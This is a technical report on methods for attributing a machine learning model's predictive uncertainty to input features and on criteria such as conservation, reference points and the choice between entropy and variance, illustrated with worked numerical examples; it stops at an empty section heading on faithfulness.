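# Criteria for judging explanations of uncertainty in machine learning

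## Kinds of uncertainty and the explanations given for them

Many machine learning models can give an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. An explanation of uncertainty describes where that estimate comes from, usually by listing each input feature's share of the uncertainty. Researchers have several ways to calculate these shares but little agreement on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

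In *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on public data to estimate how far the compressor of a ship's gas turbine has worn. The network's predictions hardly depended on the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor, so an engineer who asked only why the model predicted what it did would conclude that neither matters. But neither varies in the dataset, so the network could not learn what effect they have. When Depeweg and colleagues examined the network's uncertainty instead, exactly those two inputs stood out, because any departure from their constant values made its predictions highly uncertain.

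When that model is used on a ship in warmer air, the engineer sees a wide error band and needs to know the reason for it to decide what to do next. Here, data from other weather would reduce the uncertainty. If the uncertainty came from a noisy process that no sensor captures, more records of the same sort would not help.

### Splitting the total

Predictive uncertainty is the total uncertainty a model assigns to one prediction. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. The rest, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise in the process that produced the data, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it.

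The survey *Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with car sales. An 80% chance that a car beats its quarterly sales target reflects how changeable the market is. For a newly launched car, the forecast may be 20%, but that figure is itself uncertain because there is so little sales history behind it. The distinction matters to anyone acting on a forecast. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* that a planner has to hedge against an input that is volatile by nature, but might be able to fix a local gap in the historical data.

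Most methods tell the two parts apart by comparing several models, or several random passes through one model. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units in a single network at each pass. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights and draws a new set of weights each time. If the models disagree, the training data were not enough to determine the prediction, but if they all predict a noisy outcome, the outcome itself is probably noisy.

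When the prediction is a number, the usual measure of uncertainty is variance, and the split is the law of total variance:

total variance = mean of the models' noise variances + variance of the models' means

Suppose one model predicts 10 with a noise variance of 1, and another predicts 14 with a noise variance of 3. The aleatoric part is the mean noise variance, which is 2. The epistemic part is the variance of the predictions, which is 4 because they are each 2 away from their average of 12, and the total variance is 6.

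When the prediction is a set of class probabilities, the usual measure is entropy: minus the sum, over the classes, of each probability times its natural logarithm. The unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.06. The total is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, and it splits like this:

total entropy = mean of the models' entropies + mutual information

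Mutual information is how much one would learn about the outcome, on average, by finding out which model is right. It is zero if the models all agree.

| Predictions of two models | Total entropy | Mean entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5), so a user who sees only the total cannot tell them apart. In the top row each model is fairly confident and they contradict each other, which more data might resolve. In the bottom row both models treat the outcome as a coin toss. (Whether the two parts really separate this cleanly is in dispute, as Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, though they keep the split.)

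Some methods use a simpler score, the ensemble variance, which is the spread of the models' predictions. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on evaluation, both explain this score and call it predictive uncertainty. But it is only the epistemic term of the variance split, because it leaves out the noise each model expects. For the two pairs in the table, the ensemble variance of the first class's probability is 0.16 in the top row and zero in the bottom row, so an explanation of this score would have nothing to explain in the bottom row, however uncertain the prediction.

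### Borrowing from explanations of predictions

Nearly every method for explaining uncertainty starts from a method for explaining predictions. A feature attribution is a list of numbers for how much each input feature contributed to a model's prediction. For a linear model this is easy. If the model computes 3a − b, and a is 2 and b is 1, then a contributes 6, b contributes −1, and the prediction is 5. For a deep network there is no such obvious answer, and several recipes compete:

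- Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature.
- Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies by the distance moved.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it.
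- Shapley values, from game theory, average the change a feature makes when it joins each possible combination of the other features.
- LIME makes random variations of the input, runs the model on them and fits a small linear model to the results.

Most of these give the same result on a linear model with no constant term. Bley and colleagues point out that the first four all reduce to weight times value if the reference point is zero. Their results differ when the model is nonlinear.

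An uncertainty attribution also lists feature contributions, but to the model's uncertainty about its prediction rather than to the prediction itself. The two lists can differ greatly. Watson and colleagues give an example with two features, X and Z, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome follows a normal distribution whose mean is X and whose standard deviation is Z. An attribution for the prediction credits only X, even though Z alone determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

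The same feature can drive both a model's prediction and its uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues describe a model that relies heavily on floor area to predict house prices. When a house is far larger than any in the training data, its size makes the prediction uncertain but is still the main influence on the predicted price. A feature that makes a model uncertain does not necessarily lower its prediction.

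### Attribution applied to an uncertainty score

The most direct way to explain uncertainty is to apply an attribution method to the uncertainty score instead of the prediction. This is possible because the score is also a function of the input.

Depeweg and colleagues used slopes to measure how sensitive each kind of uncertainty is to each input feature. For each test input, they drew 200 sets of weights from a Bayesian neural network and, for every set, 200 values of a latent variable, an extra random input that stands in for unmeasured causes. This took 40,000 passes per input. From these they estimated the epistemic and aleatoric parts, calculated the slope of each part with respect to each feature, and averaged the absolute values over the test data. The result is one list of sensitivities for each kind of uncertainty, for the model as a whole. They used standard deviations so that the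 uncertainties have the same unit as the prediction. This makes the numbers easier to read, but standard deviations do not add the way variances do, so the two lists are not shares of one total.

The slope of the noise with respect to a variable does not measure how much of the noise that variable accounts for. One of the test functions has a noise level of 3|cos(x₂/2)|, which depends only on x₂. When x₂ is zero, the noise is at its maximum of 3 and the curve is flat, so the slope is zero. Averaging over many inputs solves this problem for questions about the model in general, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know about that one input.

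Shapley values come closer to giving each feature's share of the uncertainty. Watson and colleagues compute the total, aleatoric or epistemic entropy from an ensemble, as in the table above, and measure how far each feature's value moves that entropy from its average over the data. In the example with X and Z, Z contributes ln z + 1 nats and X contributes nothing. A Z value of 0.9 adds 0.895 nats relative to the average input, and a value of 0.1 subtracts 1.303. A negative contribution means that the feature makes this prediction less uncertain than usual.

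Shapley values need a score for every combination of features, including combinations in which some are missing. Anyone using this method must therefore decide how to measure uncertainty when a feature is missing, and the choice changes the results. Watson and colleagues describe two options. One runs the full model on many possible values of the missing feature and averages the resulting entropies. The other measures how uncertain the outcome would be to someone who did not know the feature's value.

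Suppose a switch completely determines a yes-or-no outcome and is on half the time. The full model is certain whatever the switch's position, so the averaged entropy is always zero and the switch gets an attribution of zero. Under the other option, the entropy is 0.693 nats for a person who cannot see the switch and zero once they see it, so the switch gets −0.693. Both attributions are correct, but the first shows whether this value of the feature makes the prediction more uncertain than usual, while the second shows how much knowing the feature helps. Watson and colleagues used the averaging option in all their experiments. Koenen and colleagues also used it, explaining that the alternative requires a separate probability distribution for every combination of known features.

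The other difficulty is the number of feature combinations, which Watson and colleagues put at more than 500 billion for 40 features. Half of the total weight falls on the very small and very large combinations, which make up only about 0.1% of the total number. Sampling therefore helps a good deal, but it gives an approximation.

They trained networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits that people often confuse. The upper loop of a 9 and the downward hook of a 7 lowered the epistemic uncertainty, and an 8 with an odd angle and a small bottom loop raised it. For one film review, the words that raised the prediction's entropy came from the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". These examples are plausible, but they were chosen by eye, and an explanation can look plausible without reflecting what the model computes.

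Koenen and colleagues extend the entropy method from predictions of a single number or class to forecasts with several parts, such as the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m. Suppose both temperatures follow normal distributions, and a feature raises the correlation between them from 0 to 0.8 but changes nothing else. The uncertainty about each temperature alone stays the same, so an hour-by-hour attribution gives the feature zero, even though the uncertainty about the pair falls by 0.511 nats. Koenen and colleagues therefore compute attributions for each part alone, for each part given the earlier ones, and for the whole forecast. The second set adds up to the third, and a separate term measures a feature's effect on the dependence between parts.

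For images, which have thousands of pixels, Wang, Joshi and colleagues propose UA-Backprop, which needs less computation, in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*. The method works backwards from the uncertainty score in three steps. First, it divides the score among the classes, which is simple because entropy is already a sum over classes. For the contradictory pair from the table, each class gets 0.184, half of the epistemic 0.368. Second, it passes each class's amount back to the network's raw outputs (the numbers that a final step turns into probabilities), using weights that sum to one so that the total stays the same. Third, it spreads each of those amounts over the pixels, using an existing gradient method to find the regions that affect each raw output, and averages the maps from all the models in the ensemble.

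Wang and colleagues require every pixel's contribution to be positive because they believe uncertainty comes from imperfections in the input. This rules out results like the loop of the 9, which lowers uncertainty. Users comparing a UA-Backprop map with a Shapley map should know that the UA-Backprop map has no negative regions because of this assumption about what an explanation should contain, not because of the image.

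### Attribution applied to a predicted variance

Explaining only the uncertainty that comes from noise in the data does not require an ensemble. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, add an output to an already trained network to predict the variance of the outcome. Any attribution method can then explain this output as it would an ordinary prediction. Schiller compares the available methods in a doctoral proposal, *Explaining Uncertainty*, and rates this one as computationally efficient and simpler to adopt than the others, but unable to capture epistemic uncertainty.

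Watson and colleagues do something similar in one of their experiments. They fit one model to the outcome, measure its errors, and train a second model to predict the logarithm of the squared error from the same features. The second model's Shapley values are the explanation. Both designs explain a learned estimate of the noise. If that estimate is poor, even a perfectly accurate attribution will point the user to the wrong features.

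### Covariance across an ensemble

Bley and colleagues work in the opposite order, first explaining each model's prediction and then looking at how the explanations vary. Ensemble variance is a weighted sum of products of the models' predictions, and a product of two predictions is more natural to attribute to pairs of features than to single features. Squaring a linear model, for instance, produces terms like x₁x₂. Bley and colleagues attribute each product to pairs by multiplying the two models' feature attributions. Summing the weighted terms gives the covariance matrix of the attributions across the ensemble.

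A small example makes this less abstract. Two models explain their predictions for the same input with two features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Across the two models, feature 1's contribution has a variance of 1, feature 2's has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.5. The covariance appears twice in the matrix, so the four entries sum to 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.25, which is the ensemble variance. Each feature's contribution differs a lot between the models, but the differences largely cancel because the model with the larger contribution from feature 1 has the smaller contribution from feature 2.

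Most users want one number per feature, not a matrix, and Bley and colleagues offer two ways to get it. The "diagonal" summary keeps only the variances, which are 1 and 0.25 here. Variances are never negative, so this summary can show a feature adding to the uncertainty but not reducing it. The "marginal" summary also divides each interaction equally between the two features involved, which gives 0.5 and −0.25. Feature 2 therefore adds to the uncertainty in the diagonal summary but reduces it in the marginal one. A criterion for good explanations should probably settle this kind of disagreement.

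### Counterfactuals

The remaining approach is to give a counterfactual explanation of uncertainty, a changed version of the input on which the model would be more certain. The best-known method is CLUE, which Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Getting a CLUE*. It needs a generative model, a second network that can produce realistic inputs from a compact code. As Bley and colleagues describe it, CLUE searches these codes for one that changes the input as little as possible while lowering the uncertainty as much as possible. Given a smudged digit, CLUE returns a similar, cleaner one, and the difference between the two images shows the user which parts of the original made the model uncertain.

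That difference can also serve as an attribution map. According to Wang and colleagues, *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) combines CLUE with a path integral of the kind used in Integrated Gradients to better estimate each pixel's contribution.

Most objections to CLUE concern its generative model, which takes extra work to train, can be unreliable on complex images, and can introduce its own biases into the explanation. Each input also needs its own search, which Wang and colleagues consider too slow for real-time use. But a person can look at a changed input and understand it without knowing the units of uncertainty, and Bley and colleagues credit CLUE with good human interpretability. It is less clear that CLUE identifies a cause, because a small edit that lowers the uncertainty need not undo whatever raised it.

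### Two questions under one name

Schiller separates two directions of research: one is about why a model is unsure of a prediction, and the other is about how reliable an explanation is. The explanation in the second case may well be an ordinary explanation of a prediction.

*A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of uncertainty in AI-assisted decisions: the data, the model, the explanation method and the human user. An explanation of why a model is unsure should account for data and model uncertainty. Uncertainty from the explanation method makes the explanation itself uncertain. LIME, for example, varies the input at random, so two runs can give different attributions for the same prediction. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) compares the uncertainty of attributions from LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling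 version of Shapley values) and two other methods, and finds no strong correlation between how large a feature's attribution is and how uncertain it is.

The term "uncertainty attribution" is used for two different things. Perez and colleagues use it for dividing a model's predictive entropy among the input features. Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, use it for putting error bars on ordinary feature attributions. They train many models on varying subsets of the data, compute each feature's attribution under every model and report the variance. A search for the term returns both uses, sometimes with no note of the difference.

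Uncertainty about an explanation and an explanation of uncertainty can be the same number. The variance of a feature's attribution across an ensemble, which Shaikhina and colleagues treat as uncertainty about the explanation, is the diagonal entry that Bley and colleagues treat as an explanation of uncertainty. In the example above, feature 1 contributes 3 under one model and 1 under the other. This can be read as "we do not know how much feature 1 matters" or as "disagreement about feature 1 is a reason the predictions differ". Both readings are fair because they describe the same disagreement between models. Shaikhina and colleagues also found a connection in their data. On a census dataset, the variance of exact Shapley values was more than five times as high for inputs on which the models were unusually uncertain, although SmoothGrad, one of the five methods they tried, showed no such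 rise.

The readings differ when the explanation method adds randomness of its own. Running LIME several times on one fixed model produces different attributions but the same prediction. There is no ensemble variance to explain, and the variance of the attributions is entirely sampling noise. Schiller and colleagues therefore say that the covariance method is valid only with attribution methods that meet certain conditions, which LIME and sampled Shapley values do not meet.

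### Criteria that already exist

The methods above produce similar-looking lists of numbers, but a number may be a slope in one list, a deviation from the average input in another, and a measure of disagreement between models in a third. This makes it hard to say which method is best, and for a long time each new method came with its own test. Schiller and colleagues complain that the resulting studies are hard to compare. Löfström and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on explanations and uncertainty, and also found that evaluation was fragmented, focused on models and paid little attention to users.

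Research on explanations of predictions faced the same problem earlier and made some progress. In *Considerations for Evaluation and Generalization in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2018) distinguish three levels of evaluation. Functionally grounded evaluation is purely computational, human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, and application-grounded evaluation gives real users a real task. For the turbine model, a researcher at the first level might replace the features with the largest attributions and measure whether the uncertainty falls. At the second, volunteers might use the explanation to guess which of two readings would make the model less certain. At the third, the researcher would test whether having the explanations on board helped ship's engineers make better decisions. Each level is much more expensive than the one before, but its results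 are also much more relevant to real use.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature on computational evaluation in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and drew from it a list of twelve desirable properties of explanations, known as Co-12. They wrote it with explanations of predictions in mind. Schiller and colleagues went through it to see what carries over to uncertainty, and adapted four of the properties:

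- Correctness, more often called faithfulness, is how well the attribution reflects the way the model arrives at its uncertainty estimate.
- Consistency means that the same input gets the same explanation each time.
- Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations.
- Compactness means that the explanation is short and sparse enough for a person to take in.

Schiller and colleagues left out the other eight properties because putting them into practice depends on the application or requires involving users, or because they raise conceptual problems when used to judge explanations of uncertainty. They do not say which reason applies to which property, so the omission should not count as evidence that the eight are irrelevant. One of the eight, coherence, is agreement with what people already know or believe about the subject, and it reappears in altered form. Schiller and colleagues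 also add a fifth property, conveyance, which is how reliably uncertainty from a source, such as the air temperature in the turbine data, reaches the attribution of the features concerned.

A computer can score all five properties, so the whole framework belongs to the first of the three levels. None of the properties requires the contributions to sum to the uncertainty they are supposed to explain, a requirement that Wang and colleagues place first among the goals of their method.

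## Whether the contributions add up to the uncertainty

People act on the size of an uncertainty estimate. A grid operator who sees a variance of 9 in tomorrow's demand forecast will hold more power in reserve than one who sees a variance of 1. If an explanation lists how much each feature contributed to the variance of 9, the operator will expect the contributions to add up to 9. With many methods they don't, and the total may be 18 or a negative number, even when the method ranks the features sensibly.

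Conservation, which Wang and colleagues call completeness, requires the contributions to sum to the quantity explained. It usually appears with two other requirements. Zero credit means that a feature the model ignores gets a contribution of exactly zero. Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same explanation, even if they differ internally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states all three formally for explanations of predictions. Applying them to uncertainty means replacing the prediction with the uncertainty score. But a feature can then be irrelevant either because the models ignore it or because they use it but its value doesn't affect how much they disagree.

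### What the proofs cover

In UA-Backprop, the contributions add up to the uncertainty by construction, because the shares at each of its three steps sum to one. Wang and colleagues calculate the shares for the last two steps with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each number and divides the results by their sum.

A softmax never returns exactly zero, so zero credit can hold only approximately. Suppose an image has two pixels with relevances of 0.3 and 0, and the softmax temperature, which controls how evenly the uncertainty is divided between them, is 0.3. The exponentials are 2.72 and 1, so the pixel with no effect still gets 27% of the uncertainty. At a temperature of 0.05, it gets about 0.2%. Implementation invariance depends, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, on the gradient method used in the last step. Their experiments use FullGrad, which counts the effect of bias terms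 (constants that each layer adds) throughout the network, so it can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function with different biases.

Dividing any set of positive numbers by their sum and multiplying by the uncertainty makes them add up to the uncertainty, even if the numbers are random. A proof of conservation therefore guarantees that the contributions have the right total, but the method may still assign large contributions to the wrong features.

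Bley and colleagues prove that their covariance method satisfies conservation and zero credit if the explanations of the individual models do. If each model's contributions sum to its prediction, the entries of the covariance matrix sum to the ensemble variance. If no model uses a feature and every model's explanation gives it zero, every entry involving that feature is zero. They don't prove implementation invariance, and conservation doesn't imply it. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can conserve the total and still treat equivalent networks differently.

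The condition for conservation often fails in small ways. The version of LRP that Bley and colleagues use assigns part of the relevance to bias terms, so that part never reaches a feature. Gradient × Input also leaves out the biases. The entries of the matrix sum to the variance of the models' total contributions, which can differ from the variance of their predictions. If two models predict 7 and 5 but their contributions sum to 6.5 and 5, the entries sum to 0.56 instead of 1.

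A feature can also get zero credit for the uncertainty when the models disagree about its effect. If one model predicts 1 when a switch is on and 0 when it is off, and another predicts the reverse, their predictions are always 1 apart. The variance is therefore 0.25 in both positions, and an attribution method applied directly to the variance gives the switch zero. The covariance method, with "off" as the reference, gives the switch a variance of 1, because turning it on adds 1 to one prediction and subtracts 1 from the other. The zero is useful for finding out whether the switch's position affects the uncertainty, while the 1 is useful for finding out what the models have failed to learn, since they completely disagree about what the switch does.

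If we replace them with two models that ignore the switch, one always predicting 1 and the other always predicting 0, the variance is still 0.25 everywhere, but the covariance method gives the switch a contribution of zero. The method can therefore give different explanations for two ensembles with identical uncertainty, even if it treats equivalent networks alike.

### From variance to pairs of features

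The covariance matrix comes from multiplying out the variance. For M models with predictions y₁ to y_M and an average of ȳ, the ensemble variance is

s² = (1/M) Σₘ (yₘ − ȳ)²

This equals the mean of the squared predictions minus the square of their mean:

s² = (1/M) Σₘ yₘ² − (1/M²) Σₘ Σₙ yₘyₙ

Every term is now a product of two predictions. For two models the formula is (y₁² + y₂² − 2y₁y₂)/4, so predictions of 7 and 5 give (49 + 25 − 70)/4 = 1.

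Suppose each prediction is a sum of feature contributions, and write rᵢₘ for the contribution of feature i in model m. Multiplying two such sums gives one term per pair of features, just as (a + b)(c + d) gives ac + ad + bc + bd. Collecting the terms for features i and j leaves

Rᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σₘ (rᵢₘ − r̄ᵢ)(rⱼₘ − r̄ⱼ)

where r̄ᵢ is the average contribution of feature i. This is the covariance of the two features' contributions across the ensemble, so an explanation for d features is a d × d matrix.

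For linear models without a constant term, each entry is the covariance of two features' weights multiplied by the values of those features. A feature adds to the variance on its own only if its value isn't zero and the models disagree about its weight. Bley and colleagues also show that for piecewise linear networks explained with Gradient × Input, each entry is half the second derivative of the variance multiplied by the two feature values. The entry therefore depends on how the variance curves, which a method that uses a single slope can't measure.

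A similar matrix appears with Gaussian processes, which predict a whole normal distribution without separate ensemble members. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) treats the Shapley values of such a prediction as random, with an average for each feature and a d × d covariance matrix. For one class of Gaussian processes, it calculates both with exact formulas instead of sampling.

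Written as formulas, the diagonal and marginal summaries of the matrix (diag and marg for short) are

diagᵢ = Rᵢᵢ

margᵢ = Rᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rᵢⱼ

A feature's Marg score is also the covariance between its contribution and the sum of all contributions. The Marg scores add up to the same total as the matrix, so they add up to the variance whenever the matrix does. Diag leaves out the interactions, so its total can be too high or too low.

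### A worked example

This example was made up for this report. Two thermometers hang side by side, and in the training data they always gave the same reading. Two linear models use the readings to make predictions. The data could only determine that each model's two weights sum to 4, so model A ended up with weights (3, 1) and model B with (1, 3). Today the first thermometer reads 2 and the second reads 1.

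| | Thermometer 1 | Thermometer 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The variance of the predictions is 1. The contributions of thermometer 1 have a variance of 4, those of thermometer 2 have a variance of 1, and their covariance is −2. The matrix therefore has rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1), and its entries sum to 1, as they should. The next table compares the explanations and adds the case in which both thermometers read 1. Both models then predict 4, so the variance is zero.

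| Explanation | Readings (2, 1), variance 1 | Sum | Readings (1, 1), variance 0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diag | (4, 1) | 5 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Marg | (2, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | (2, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Shapley values from zero | (2, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Gradient × Input | (4, −2) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

For any ensemble of linear models without a constant term, Gradient × Input gives each feature exactly twice the contribution that marg does. The variance of such an ensemble is quadratic, and the slope at the end of a quadratic curve is twice the average slope from zero to that point. Doubling every contribution leaves the order of the features unchanged. The feature-flipping tests of Bley and colleagues depend only on that order, which may be why Gradient × Input and its marg counterpart scored almost equally in them.

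### Features that lower the uncertainty

Marg gives thermometer 2 a contribution of −1. The variance in this example is (x₁ − x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are the readings. If thermometer 2 had read 0, the variance would have been 4, and its actual reading of 1 lowers the variance to 1. If thermometer 1 had read 0, the same reading of 1 would have raised the variance from 0 to 1. The Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −3 and +1, which is −1. So thermometer 2 does lower the uncertainty here, as long as the user understands that it does so by offsetting thermometer 1.

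The two models give thermometer 2 weights of 1 and 3, which differ as much as their weights for thermometer 1. The −1 therefore doesn't show that the models have learned thermometer 2's weight any better, and an engineer would be wrong to conclude from it that this sensor needs no more data.

Wang and colleagues require contributions to be positive and to sum to the total, so neither thermometer can get less than 0 or more than 1. Such a list can't show that thermometer 1 would produce a variance of 4 by itself, which is a serious loss even if the map is tidier. The requirement assumes that uncertainty comes from imperfect input, which may suit a smudged photograph. In the thermometer example, both readings could be perfect, and the uncertainty arises because the two never differed in the models' training data.

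When both thermometers read 1, diag reports a contribution of 1 for each, although the models agree perfectly and the prediction isn't uncertain. The models were trained on matching readings, for which it makes no difference how they divide the weight. Diag's numbers could serve as a warning that the models will disagree once the readings differ. Disagreements that cancel are therefore worth reporting, but under a separate name and next to the total, because a user who mistakes them for shares of the uncertainty will look for a problem that this prediction doesn't have.

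Diag can also add up to too little, and the shortfall depends on how finely the input is divided. Suppose a feature contributes 4 in one model and 0 in the other, which is a variance of 4. If the dataset stores the feature in two identical columns and each gets half the weight, each column contributes 2 or 0 and has a variance of 1. Diag then adds up to 2, half the original variance, even though the models' predictions haven't changed. With 100 identical columns, diag would add up to 1% of the variance. Marg adds up to 4 in every case. Images have the same problem because neighbouring pixels often act together, and summing diag over the pixels of an object leaves out every interaction between them.

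Bley and colleagues give two reasons for using diag anyway. It did better than marg in their feature-flipping tests, and they think that interactions are hard to assign to single features and hold only close to the input. Both reasons concern how features are ranked, and neither makes diag's scores add up to the uncertainty.

In the thermometer example, the uncertainty comes from the mismatch between the readings, which neither summary can show. The full matrix comes closer. Bley and colleagues used it on an ensemble of ten networks that forecast German electricity prices, and looked at three days in February 2020 when a storm caused extremely high wind power. Around midnight, high renewable production and low demand had a strong joint effect that added to the uncertainty. This made the researchers suspect that the relevant factor was residual demand, meaning demand minus renewable production.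 Over the whole month, the uncertainty tended to be higher when residual demand was lower. The researchers would have been unlikely to think of this from separate numbers for demand and production, though one month of data from one market can't establish a cause.

### The reference point

Suppose the outcome is a fair coin toss regardless of the input. The entropy is 0.693 nats for every input, and no feature has any effect. Conservation requires the contributions to sum to 0.693, but zero credit requires each to be zero, so no explanation can satisfy both.

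*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also reports that conservation leads to a contradiction if there is no reference point. It argues that the property is intuitive but too restrictive, and drops it. Of the usual axioms it keeps only linearity, under which the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. That seems more drastic than necessary for uncertainty. The coin-toss problem disappears if the contributions only have to sum to the difference between the uncertainty at the input and the uncertainty at a reference input. That difference is zero here, and the remaining 0.693 nats can be reported separately as uncertainty that was present before any feature was considered. Sarpong and Commey write additive explanations with an offset of this kind.

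Different definitions of completeness also explain an apparent disagreement about Integrated Gradients. Wang and colleagues consider it complete only if the starting image has zero uncertainty. Sarpong and Commey consider it always complete, because they compare the sum of the contributions with the difference in uncertainty between the input and the starting point.

The contributions change with the reference, however. Here is the thermometer example again, with readings of (2, 1) and Integrated Gradients from three different starting points:

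| Reference readings | Variance there | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (2, −1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | (0, −3) | −3 |

The first two references have no uncertainty and both lists sum to 1, but thermometer 2 lowers the uncertainty in one list and has no effect in the other. We can't use conservation to decide which list is right, because each explains the uncertainty relative to a different reference. For a user in this situation, (1, 1) is probably the more useful reference because it is an ordinary reading from the training data, and comparing against it attributes the whole increase to thermometer 1 having moved away from that reading.

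The usual reference for images is a black or white picture, and *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* explains why this causes problems. A blank picture belongs to no class, which is useful when explaining a class score, because the score should be low there. But the network may be very uncertain about such a picture. Suppose a classifier of ten digits has an entropy of 2.3 nats for a blank picture, the maximum possible, and 0.9 nats for a smudged digit. The contributions sum to −1.4, so a user who asks why the smudged digit is uncertain gets mostly reasons why it is less uncertain than a blank. Black pixels also get no credit against a black reference, even if the uncertainty comes from a missing stroke. And the straight path between the two pictures passes through faint images unlike anything in the training data.

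Perez and colleagues solve the first problem by using a different reference for each image, a CLUE-style counterfactual that has the same predicted class as the original and almost no entropy. The contributions then add up to nearly all of the original's entropy. In their full method, the path from the reference to the original also runs through realistic images.

They tested the references by blurring the pixels with the largest contributions and measuring how much entropy this removed. With Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits, blurring removed 51% of the entropy with the plain reference and 87% with the new one at the same stage of the test. For a network that detects smiles in photographs, the share rose from 9% to 22%, and to 39% when they also used the realistic path. These are large gains, but the test mainly checks how the pixels are ranked and gives little evidence about whether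 the sizes of the contributions are right.

The new reference still involves a choice. Suppose a digit could be a 4 or a 9 and the network slightly prefers 4. The reference will be a clear 4, and the explanation will show what keeps the image from being a clear 4. Using a clear 9 as the reference would produce a different map with nearly the same total. Each image also has its own reference, so a contribution of 0.2 in one map isn't directly comparable with 0.2 in another.

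The Shapley methods for entropy compare each input with the average over the data rather than with a single reference, which is sensible for finding unusual cases. But the contributions for an input of average uncertainty sum to zero, however high that average is. If a model is equally uncertain about every input, the contributions sum to zero for all of them.

Some methods have a reference that is easy to overlook. LRP assigns a contribution of zero to any feature whose value is zero. In standardised data zero is the training average, so a feature with an average value could never contribute to the uncertainty. Bley and colleagues dealt with this in the electricity study by replacing each input x with four versions, 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x, which are never all zero at once.

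### Entropy or variance

All of this assumes agreement on which quantity to divide. Koenen and colleagues list variance, entropy and the width of a prediction interval among the quantities researchers have used. They prefer entropy because it captures the uncertainty of a whole distribution.

The choice between entropy and variance can change which contributions look large. In the earlier example with a noise level Z, a value of 0.9 added 0.895 nats of entropy and a value of 0.1 subtracted 1.303. For the variance, which is Z² and averages 0.333, the same two values add 0.477 and subtract 0.323. The lower noise level therefore has the larger contribution in magnitude for entropy, but the smaller one for variance.

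The choice of uncertainty measure can also create or remove interactions between features. Suppose the noise variance is normally 1, humidity adds 1 and vibration adds 4. The total variance is 6, and the two features' contributions add up exactly to the increase of 5. Entropy grows with half the logarithm of the variance, so humidity alone raises it by 0.347 nats and vibration alone by 0.805, but together they raise it by only 0.896. If humidity instead doubled the variance and vibration tripled it, the total variance would again be 6, but the entropy contributions of 0.347 and 0.549 would now add up to the joint effect. The separate increases in variance would be 1 and 2, leaving 2 of the total increase that belongs to neither feature alone.

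The entropy of a numerical outcome also depends on the unit and can be negative. Switching from metres to centimetres adds 4.6 nats to the entropy of every prediction, so a feature's percentage of the entropy is meaningless. Differences from a reference are unaffected, which is a good reason for the entropy methods to report only those. Variance has a real zero, and a change of unit multiplies all contributions by the same factor, so their percentages stay the same.

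For classification, the two measures of disagreement are related because the epistemic part of the entropy can be approximated from variances. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) does this by adding up one term per class, the variance of the class's probability across the models divided by twice its average. If two models predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the approximation gives 0.020 nats, which is correct to three decimals. For the contradictory pair from the earlier table, it gives 0.32, while the exact value is 0.368.

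The two measures differ because the entropy version divides by the average probability. Suppose the models give a disease probabilities of 0% and 2%. The variance is 0.0001, and the entropy term for this class is 0.005 nats. The same variance around an average of 50% would give only 0.0001 nats, a fiftieth as much. A doctor who worries about missing rare diseases would probably want the entropy version, because the disagreement would barely show in an explanation of the plain variance. The grid operator, whose costs depend on errors in megawatts, has more use for a variance or an interval width.

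## Faithfulness to the model's uncertainty estimate

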